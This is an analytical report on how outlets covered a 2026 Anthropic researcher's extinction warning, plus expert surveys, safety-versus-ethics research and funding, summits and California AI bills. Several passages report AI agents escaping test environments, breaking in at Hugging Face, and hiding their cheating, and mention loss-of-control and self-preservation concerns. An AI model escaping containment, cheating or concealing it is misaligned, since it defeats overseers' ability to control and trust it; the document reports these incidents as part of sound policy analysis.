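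Axios explained the term "doom" most fully, but its list of estimates shows how hard the term is to use consistently. The article puts Hubinger's figure for the death of all humans within ten years beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction, with no date, and Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Outlets also describe the same estimate differently. Hinton's 10–20% is for "human extinction" in Axios and for "AI-driven catastrophe" in Fortune's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If catastrophe includes disasters that people survive, Hinton appears more pessimistic in Axios than in Fortune.

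Axios also tried to explain what a researcher means by 10%. Inside an AI company, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison wrongly suggests that the two estimates rest on similar evidence. Aircraft engineers can draw on records of past flights, while Hubinger has no past superintelligences to study.

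The figure is still alarming even though it is uncertain. If someone thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the risk is 1% and a one-third chance that it is 28%, her overall estimate is 10%. For deciding whether to board the plane, this is as bad as a 10% rate measured by an engineer. But new evidence should change her estimate more than it would change the measured rate, because one good study might move her most of the way to either 1% or 28%. A report that called the estimate both uncertain and alarming would be more accurate than one that made readers choose between the two.

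Fortune's first report, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), quoted Hubinger's estimate with its time limit and the word "personally". It then compared the figure with a 2022 survey of AI researchers, in which the typical answer was 5% for extinction "or similarly severe outcomes" and 10% in a question about losing control of AI. The comparison shows readers that Hubinger is not an eccentric, but Nolan gave no time limit for the survey's figures, and "similarly severe outcomes" is a wider category than the death of everyone. Representative Ro Khanna simplified further, writing that Anthropic's alignment lead "says there's a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction", with no time limit.

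AP avoided the problem by giving no probability. Its first version, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), also softened Coxon's sentence. It changed "the people building AI" to some people working on AI, and "kill us all" to "threaten human life". The first change was reasonable, since Coxon could not speak for everyone in the industry. The second made the claim vaguer, because "threaten human life" could also describe a faulty medical device. A fuller version the next day, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), added support from two Anthropic employees but still gave no probability.

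AP was careless about a different number, reporting that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people when other outlets gave that figure for views. One person can view a post several times, and many people probably viewed the posts to mock them.

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* recommended reading Coxon's warning aloud by a campfire with a flashlight under one's chin. It also explained that his real point was about competition between companies leading to AI that nobody can control. It quoted Hubinger's agreement but not his estimate. Coxon himself told Axios that the word "doom" was "kind of silly".

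Only the Daily Wire quoted Hubinger's statement that the risk from present models is low, which readers need to understand his 10%. It also gave by far the most space to present-day harms, including an estimate of 165,000 jobs lost to AI in 2026. But it presented these harms as what people generally mean when they "talk about AI killing us all", and said that all of them were related to misalignment, or AI with goals that conflict with human interests. Hubinger plainly meant that everyone might die. And when a data broker sells someone's personal details, the software is probably doing what its owner wants, so the harm isn't a case of misalignment.

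### Why this warning spread

Coxon was far from the first person to leave an AI company with a public warning. The view counts in this table come from Lichtenberg and Forlini.

| Date | Who left | Stated concern | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Google | AI's risks, which he wanted to discuss freely | No figure |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Safety had become less important than "shiny products" | 6.1 million |
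| January 2025 | Steven Adler, OpenAI | The race to AGI | No figure |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | A world "in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | No figure |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Self-improving superintelligence | Over 150 million in two days |

Adler announced his departure some weeks after he left. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling the race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside", which is close to what Coxon wrote 20 months later. Hitzig is the only one on the list who resigned over a product people were already using. She feared what OpenAI would do with the private thoughts users had confided to its chatbot, and announced her departure in a *New York Times* essay.

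Lichtenberg mainly attributes the difference to anger over data centres, which had made the public readier to believe the worst about the AI industry. When Hinton left Google, hardly anyone objected to data centres. Opposition became the majority view in February and March 2026, and by September most Americans were worried about electricity prices and the speed of construction. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion.

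If this is right, a present-day harm drew attention towards an extinction warning, the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. But the view counts don't fit this explanation well. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning against data centres, yet his post got about a sixth as many views as Leike's had in 2024, when almost nobody was tracking opposition to data centres. Two posts prove little, and Sharma's was a two-page, footnoted letter that also dealt with crises beyond AI. Still, if resentment of data centres were the main cause, views should have risen somewhat before September.

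Coxon gave Wired a simpler explanation, the recent escapes of AI models from test environments. No earlier resignation had followed such an incident. But in July, after two OpenAI models escaped, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter drew far less reaction than Coxon's post, so the escapes cannot be the whole explanation either. The newsletter Interconnects adds that "fear sells", which is true but applies equally to warnings that few people noticed.

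Lichtenberg's alternative is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more often. Lichtenberg also describes the related information cascade, in which people reasonably copy one another. Suppose everyone has a private hint about whether a claim is true, and each hint is right two times out of three. The first two people have favourable hints and endorse the claim. The third has an unfavourable hint, but the two favourable ones outweigh it, so she endorses it too. Everyone after her is in the same position and does the same, so a million endorsements can reflect the evidence of only two people.

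A cascade can begin with a minor accident, such as which large account shares a post first. This would explain why nearly identical warnings received such different amounts of attention. Lichtenberg points out that the size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was more credible than Hinton or Sharma. The claim may still be true, because cascades spread true claims as easily as false ones.

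This explanation is too general, since it could account for almost any post that spreads unexpectedly. It also fits the public's response better than the experts'. Hubinger and Hinton had formed their views long before September, so they were not copying Coxon. Their support probably helped by giving journalists a senior employee and a Nobel laureate to quote.

As Lichtenberg notes, the two explanations are compatible, since a cascade starts more easily among people who are already angry. Better data could show how much each contributed. If resentment of data centres mattered a great deal, people in places with a local dispute should have shared the post more than similar people elsewhere. If chance and repetition mattered more, sharing should have differed little between those places, and the post should have taken off only after a few large accounts had shared it. Resentment of data centres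 is a plausible contributing cause, but there is no good evidence yet that it was the main one.

### Reporting practices

The worst confusion came from using one number or word for several outcomes. Axios listed estimates of extinction, unspecified "risk" and things going badly as if they measured the same belief, and The Daily Wire equated death on a global scale with hacked bank accounts and lost jobs. Some headlines instead presented Coxon's report of other people's beliefs as his own prediction, which made a well-supported claim look like a poorly supported one.

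The articles could have avoided these faults without being longer. One sentence can state whose estimate it is, which outcome it covers and by when, as Nolan's quotation from Hubinger did. Adding Hubinger's view that present models pose little risk would have made clear that he was talking about systems nobody has built yet. The articles that mentioned the break-ins could also have explained that these were real failures of containment in which nobody died, but few did.

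News outlets can also avoid conflation by leaving out present-day harms. AP and Gizmodo mentioned none except the break-ins. Their articles did not use job losses to support a claim about extinction, but they also did nothing for people who had lost jobs. If every outlet had done the same for weeks, critics would have had a good case that extinction warnings were distracting from present-day harms. But Marcetic's links show that several large outlets were still reporting those harms that month.

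Lichtenberg made better use of present-day harms in a story about extinction. He treated data centres as a reason people listened to Coxon, never as evidence that Coxon was right. The Next Web quoted Gary Marcus, who regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, so its readers could see that they could accept one claim without accepting the other. In February, Tech Brew (2026) had similarly covered Sharma's and Hitzig's resignations in one article about AI employees who were "loud quitting", but gave his fears about the world and her objection to advertisements as separate reasons for leaving.

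## Evidence from research communities, expert surveys and funding

The evidence only partly supports the view that the argument over AI is a quarrel between two camps of experts. AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly work apart, but experts' worries do not divide neatly in two, and there is no good evidence that the growth of safety research has reduced funding for ethics research.

### Who writes papers with whom

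For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers that twelve AI conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model then judged relevant. They classified papers with only safety terms as pure safety, papers with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They classified each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

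They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. The resulting network had 4,564 people. Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join people from the same field. It was 83.1%, compared with about half if authors chose co-authors without regard to field. Randomly shuffling the field labels confirmed that chance could not explain the gap.

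However, the 83.1% appears to leave out every link to a mixed author. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay within their own field. If safety authors have 100 links and none go to mixed authors, 73.5 are with one another and 26.5 are with ethics authors. Those 26.5 are the other 31.8% of ethics authors' links, so ethics authors have about 56.8 links among themselves. In total, 130.3 of 156.8 links are within a field, which matches the reported 83.1% without counting any links to mixed authors. Yet mixed authors make up 51% of the network, so the 83.1% describes only the more specialised half. The "mixed" label is also broad, since a safety researcher who once wrote about fairness would qualify.

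Few authors link the two fields. The best-connected 5%, about 230 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, a connection Roytburg and Miller call fragile. But the same 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains after the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of the dependence is normal in co-authorship, where a few prolific people connect everyone else. The length of the chains is better evidence of distance between the fields. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. The study omits preprints, where a lot of safety research appears.

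Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the papers' content rather than their authorship. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, and checked 272 papers themselves. They found little or no engagement in 95.4% of the papers. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright, 26 from ethics and six from safety, while 59 made a serious attempt to connect the two. Open hostility is therefore rare in the academic literature, though it may be more common on social media, which they did not study.

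They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper on making image recognition work in fog would also count as disengaged, even though its author has no reason to discuss hiring software.

### Why separation is not rivalry

A map of co-authors cannot show whether one field's growth has taken funding from the other. Close collaborators can compete for the same grant, and groups that never work together may have the same donors or different ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their analysis and acknowledge that it could be a main cause of the hostility between the fields.

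The conference data could help answer the narrower question of whether safety research has taken people from ethics research. Roytburg and Miller combined all six years into one network. A researcher could instead follow individual authors and check whether those who wrote about ethics before 2023 switched to safety more often from 2023 onward than in earlier years. If they did, and too few newcomers replaced them, ethics research would have lost researchers to safety.

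### What AI researchers worry about

Only about 6% of the papers at the twelve conferences concerned either field, so a survey of AI researchers mostly reaches people outside both. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 4,260 researchers surveyed in June and July 2024. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3,718 of them answered in their own words.

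The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Another 3.4% named existential risk, a figure O'Donovan and colleagues see as a corrective to AI safety's emphasis on speculative dangers. But only 4.5% named bias, a central subject of AI ethics, and another 4.0% named alignment and control, which the researchers counted separately from existential risk. Most respondents named something that neither camp in the press accounts treats as its main concern.

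A person's biggest worry also reveals little about their other worries. When the same researchers could tick several harms, 77% chose misinformation, according to Tech Brew (2025). Someone may name misinformation first and still see a real chance of extinction. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of "AI-doomers". If other sceptics stayed away for the same reason, the result overstates researchers' concern.

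O'Donovan and colleagues avoided suggesting an answer, but their survey has other weaknesses. Only 7.6% of the people they contacted started it, and about 5% completed it. It was available only in English, and more than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. It also predates the 2026 break-ins by AI agents.

It also found that researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%). These differences between groups are small and don't measure the effect of a warning, but they don't suggest that taking advanced AI seriously distracts researchers from ordinary harms.

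### What 272 risk experts put first

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate the same things several times and can change their minds between rounds after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

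Each expert chose the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Centralisation of power followed at 23.5%, then disinformation at 22.1%, and the loss of a shared sense of reality and AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.6% each. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of experts, so even the most common choice was only about twice as common as it would have been by chance.

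This spread rules out a consensus on one overriding danger, but it does not rule out two camps. If half the experts chose only catastrophic risks and the other half chose only familiar harms, with each half dividing its choices among several items, the totals could look just as dispersed. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could test for two camps by checking which risks the same experts chose together.

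Their severity estimates fit the two-camp picture less well. The experts judged how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Five risks stayed above 10%: three at about 12% (dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm) and two at about 11% (inequality and unemployment; centralisation of power). So the panel thought unemployment and environmental harm, usually listed among present-day harms, were almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as the dangerous capabilities that safety researchers study.

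However, "catastrophe" is a much wider term here than extinction. It meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Unemployment could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone, so a 12% chance of catastrophe is not a 12% p(doom). An 11% estimate for one risk may also describe a far milder outcome than a 12% estimate for another. Experts gave estimates only in areas they knew, so different people rated different risks, and the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163.

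These people specialise in AI risk, and some put themselves forward, so they are probably more worried than AI researchers in general. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

### Why experts disagree about p(doom)

On catastrophic risk itself, experts do seem to divide roughly into two groups. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements. Those who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that humans could always switch it off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and were more likely to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

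Field's survey mainly separates people who trust advanced AI from people who fear it, and these two groups are not the ethics and safety camps. The survey's statements did not cover discrimination, deepfakes or other present-day harms, and a researcher who documents wrongful arrests might belong to either group or to neither. The people who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to want artificial general intelligence sooner, which critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender do not.

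These groups overlap. Some 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks a danger is real but exaggerated could reasonably hold both views.

Field asked respondents about instrumental convergence, the idea in AI safety research that an AI with almost any goal would seek some of the same things along the way, such as its own survival. Only 21% knew the idea at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 21% as everyone who had heard of it.) Respondents who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement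 with it.

The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who already fears a catastrophe has more reason to read about it. Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly gave participants one of four short readings, including an argument by Stuart Russell about AI alignment and a comparison article from Wired that did not mention extinction. None of the readings changed opinions much. A few minutes of reading cannot replace years of study, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

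The sample is too small to settle the matter. Field emailed 1,090 people. About a tenth responded, and 87 of them continued into the last third of the survey. Only about ten were safety researchers, mostly from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the work. These researchers knew the terms and were by far the most worried, so they may account for much of the correlation.

### Searches, followers and grants after the 2023 warnings

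None of these surveys measures changes in attention or money. The most direct attempt to do so appeared online in late 2023, several months after the pause letter and the statement on extinction. The analysis looked at new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, made a comparison with environmental campaigning, and concluded that the warnings had probably not drawn attention or resources away from present-day harms. Its author disclosed a job in AI governance, closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

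The Google data start in January 2022. A statistical model estimated how searches about extinction risk affected searches for 14 other topics, allowing for general interest in AI. The table gives the estimates for five of these topics, with 95% intervals, in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a topic usually vary.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction risk | Change in searches after the warnings |
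|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |

Most of the 14 effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The author named copyright as a possible exception but not AI ethics, although the whole range for AI ethics is also below zero. Searches for AI ethics rose after the warnings, but according to the model they would have risen slightly more without them. This is weak evidence that the warnings distracted people from AI ethics, the topic closest to the dispute.

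This evidence is weak because the model assumes that nothing unmeasured affected both kinds of search, which the author admitted was false. A televised hearing on AI, for instance, could have led people to look up both extinction and bias on the same evening. The model would then attribute some searches about bias to interest in extinction, and could fail to detect that extinction had distracted people from bias.

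The follower figures are even harder to interpret. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, all prominent critics of the AI industry, gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the warnings or soon after. But a critic can gain followers by disputing extinction warnings, and those followers may have come for that dispute without learning anything about biased software.

The evidence on grants is more concrete. The Ford Foundation gave the DAIR Institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, which raised the annual amount from about $333,000 to $550,000. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. Neither organisation lost Ford's support while warnings of extinction were in the news. But the data cover only three recipients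 and two foundations, and grants take months to arrange, so Ford may have made some of these decisions before the warnings.

As for environmental campaigning, the author decided that it offered little reassurance, since climate change might well have distracted people from air pollution.

The analysis makes no comparison with what would have happened without the warnings. Grants to groups working on other digital problems, such as online privacy, might have shown how much of the rise to expect anyway. The author concluded that the whole question is unimportant because people who agreed about the size of each risk would soon agree about priorities. That would not help a foundation that has to divide its budget before people reach that agreement.

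### Where the money comes from now

Funding for AI safety has grown greatly since 2023. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists the main donors. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026, although many are best guesses and some money is counted twice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of each total.

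| Donor | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion expected |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million expected |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million expected |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

Work on AI's present effects has also attracted new money, though less. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative, according to Omidyar Network (2025), one of its leaders. The initiative awarded its first pooled grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour, climate and government.

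The $1.85 billion for AI safety and Humanity AI's $100 million a year do not give a direct comparison of spending on extinction and present-day harms, because both cover a broader range of work. Some safety money goes to cybersecurity or to AI's effects on young people, which is one of the OpenAI Foundation's priorities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Humanity AI members must give to at least one of five areas (democracy, education, artists, work and personal security), so a grant to help colleges adopt AI can count. Neither total includes what governments, universities and AI companies spend on their own research.

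Even a perfectly measured funding gap would not show that one cause had taken money from the other. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's came from Jaan Tallinn alone until Moskovitz joined him this year. There is no sign that these donors would otherwise have paid for research on biased hiring software. As Manifund notes, AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. If growth in its AI safety funding has displaced other spending, that spending was more likely on its other causes, which have nothing to do with AI.

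Competition is more plausible where one donor supports both kinds of work. Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $20 million in 2026. It also helped fund Kasirzadeh's research on connecting safety with ethics. Doubling the safety budget could reduce funding for the other kind of work, or the foundation could spend more on both.

### What would show that money had moved

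As with legislatures and regulators, the clearest proof would be a donor's own records showing that it dropped a grant on discrimination to pay for work on loss of control. Complaints from rejected applicants would be weaker evidence, since donors turn down good proposals every year.

Without such records, researchers could compare donors. Suppose two groups of similar foundations each gave $10 million a year to work on present-day harms before 2023, and only the first group later took up extinction risk. If the first now gives $12 million a year to present-day harms and the second gives $15 million, the first has probably moved about $3 million a year away from that work, even though it gives more than before. If both give $15 million, there is no sign of a shift. The comparison is fair only if the two groups' giving had been growing at the same rate beforehand.

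Public research agencies would make a better test than private donors, because they often divide a fixed AI budget among many applicants.

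## What laws and summits show about mixing or separating the two

If attention to one kind of harm distracts from the other, the effect should be easier to see in legislatures and summits than in surveys, because a committee or a conference can deal with only so much. Since 2023 governments have held one summit mainly about extreme risks and three with much wider agendas. The European Union has put separate rules for discrimination and large-scale risks into one law, and American legislators have written both mixed and single-purpose bills. Comparing whether politicians mixed the claims, who objected and on what grounds, and what became law gives little evidence that mixing decided the outcomes. In California, bills that placed heavy requirements on companies failed and milder ones passed, whichever kind of harm they addressed.

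### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It concentrated on the most capable models and on dangers such as bioweapons and loss of control. The organisers separated these dangers from AI's present-day harms, which they largely left out. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals objected in an open letter that the summit sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. They were applying the distraction hypothesis to a single conference.

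Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, tried to widen the agenda of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in a speech at the US embassy in London the day before she attended. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) begins with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, which "could endanger the very existence of humanity". Harris then described an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

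Harris conflated very different harms in one way, by giving them the same label. But she called the everyday harms "additional threats" and announced separate measures. Developers would have to give the government their safety test results, a national programme would collect reports of unsafe AI in hospitals, and companies would create tools to identify AI-generated content. A listener who doubted that AI endangers humanity could still support the hospital programme.

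Harris also announced that ten philanthropies had made an initial commitment of $200 million to protect workers' rights, prevent discrimination and support similar work. She used a summit on extreme risks as an occasion to announce new money for present-day harms, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. However, the foundations may well have given the money without the summit. National rivalry could also explain the speech. Sunak wanted Britain to play a major part in regulating AI, and Harris planned to stress continuing American leadership, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Vice President Harris sets out measures to limit risk* (2023). A broad definition of AI safety suited the American government, which had issued its own broad order on AI that week.

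At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm and also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights. The hosts of later summits widened the agenda much further.

| Summit | Main agenda | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Extreme risks from the most capable models | Declaration; Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes |
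| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance | About 60 countries signed a statement; Britain and the United States refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "People, Planet, Progress", with safety as one of seven themes | Voluntary declaration |

People worried about extreme risks also objected to this change. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called Paris a missed opportunity, which critics had also said of Bletchley 15 months earlier, for the opposite reason. But economic growth displaced both subjects in Paris, so the summit is poor evidence that present-day harms crowded out extreme ones. President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. JD Vance, the new American vice president, told the audience that he had come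 to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and attacked excessive regulation in general.

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This episode fits the distraction hypothesis better than any other here, because a government prioritized the most serious risks and explicitly set aside a familiar present-day harm. But the institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, whose subjects included another present-day harm, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, maintained that the institute's work would not change. If hardly any of its staff had been working on bias, the announcement did little to reduce work on that subject.

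The timing suggests another explanation, since Donald Trump had returned to office less than a month earlier. His allies were hostile to government work on bias, and Britain wanted a trade deal with him. In June 2025 his administration also renamed the American institute that Harris had announced, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Four bills in California

California offers a better comparison, because one governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on bills about both subjects in just over a year. Senate Bill (SB) 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, dealt only with catastrophic harm and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer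 Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill. If a model caused death or serious damage, a first penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, according to *California's AI Act Vetoed*. So did Mozilla, which makes open-source software, and eight California Democrats in Congress. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). She had earlier made the distraction argument to Wiener, complaining that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes.

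Newsom did not adopt that argument when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave these reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- It took no account of how people used a model. A large system would face strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.
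- It lacked a basis in "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Newsom gave these reasons while agreeing with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days, so the quality of the evidence evidently mattered to him. His reasons also conflict over how many developers the law should cover. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, it should cover more, whereas his concern for innovation points towards covering fewer.

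Some critics thought the real reason was lobbying. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* pointed out that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a Newsom confidant as a lobbyist. It also cited reports that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor with stakes in AI companies, had worked to kill the bill. This doesn't prove what moved Newsom, but other events that session make industry pressure a plausible explanation. KQED reported that two other sweeping AI proposals, one on labeling AI-generated content and one on discrimination by automated tools, died in the legislature amid similar opposition. Both dealt with present-day harms, and they did no better than the bill about catastrophe.

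After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend a better approach. One of its leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom Fortune (2024) described as a vocal opponent of SB 1047. The group recommended more openness from developers, and Wiener based SB 53 on its report. He called SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't prescribe how safe a model has to be.

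California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

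SB 53's threshold of fifty casualties is far below extinction, so a legislator can vote for the law without believing that AI might kill everyone. Its findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not extinction. The single-incident rule also excludes most present-day harms. If software wrongly stopped 100,000 people's benefits over a year, nobody would have to report it under SB 53. A gradual weakening of society of the kind Kasirzadeh describes would not count either.

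Business groups still objected, and legislators weakened the bill. The Assembly committee records that they removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million a year. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so a loss of control must now be reported only if it kills or injures someone.

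Under this change, a developer would not have to report an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control, because it caused no known deaths or injuries. The agents also tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A developer may have to report being deceived even if no one is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Legislators thus weakened the law's power to collect early evidence that could help people judge extinction claims.

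SB 53 attracted supporters who care mainly about other harms. The committee's list of supporters includes the Existential Risk Observatory and the Future of Life Institute alongside California's federation of labour unions, Oakland Privacy and Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). The trade associations objected over trade secrets, penalties, whistleblower rules and the exemption for smaller developers. They complained that this exemption left out "very real risks", so they accepted the premise of catastrophic risk while opposing the bill.

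Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. The law requires companies to have procedures for responding to suicidal users, tell people they are talking to a machine and remind minors to take breaks (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children*, 2025). In the same session the state strengthened penalties for deepfake pornography and stopped companies from escaping liability by claiming an AI had acted autonomously. Passing a law on catastrophe did not stop California from legislating on present-day harms, though nobody can know what else it might have passed without SB 53.

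Children's advocates had wanted a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). Newsom vetoed it because he thought its broad restrictions might lead to a total ban on minors using the chatbots. Technology groups had made similar criticisms in advertisements and letters, and two of them came to support SB 243 as the milder alternative. Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project withdrew their support for SB 243, arguing that negotiators had weakened it.

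| Subject | Demanding bill | Milder bill |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | SB 1047: vetoed, September 2024 | SB 53: signed, September 2025 |
| Harm to children from chatbots | AB 1064: vetoed, October 2025 | SB 243: signed, October 2025 |

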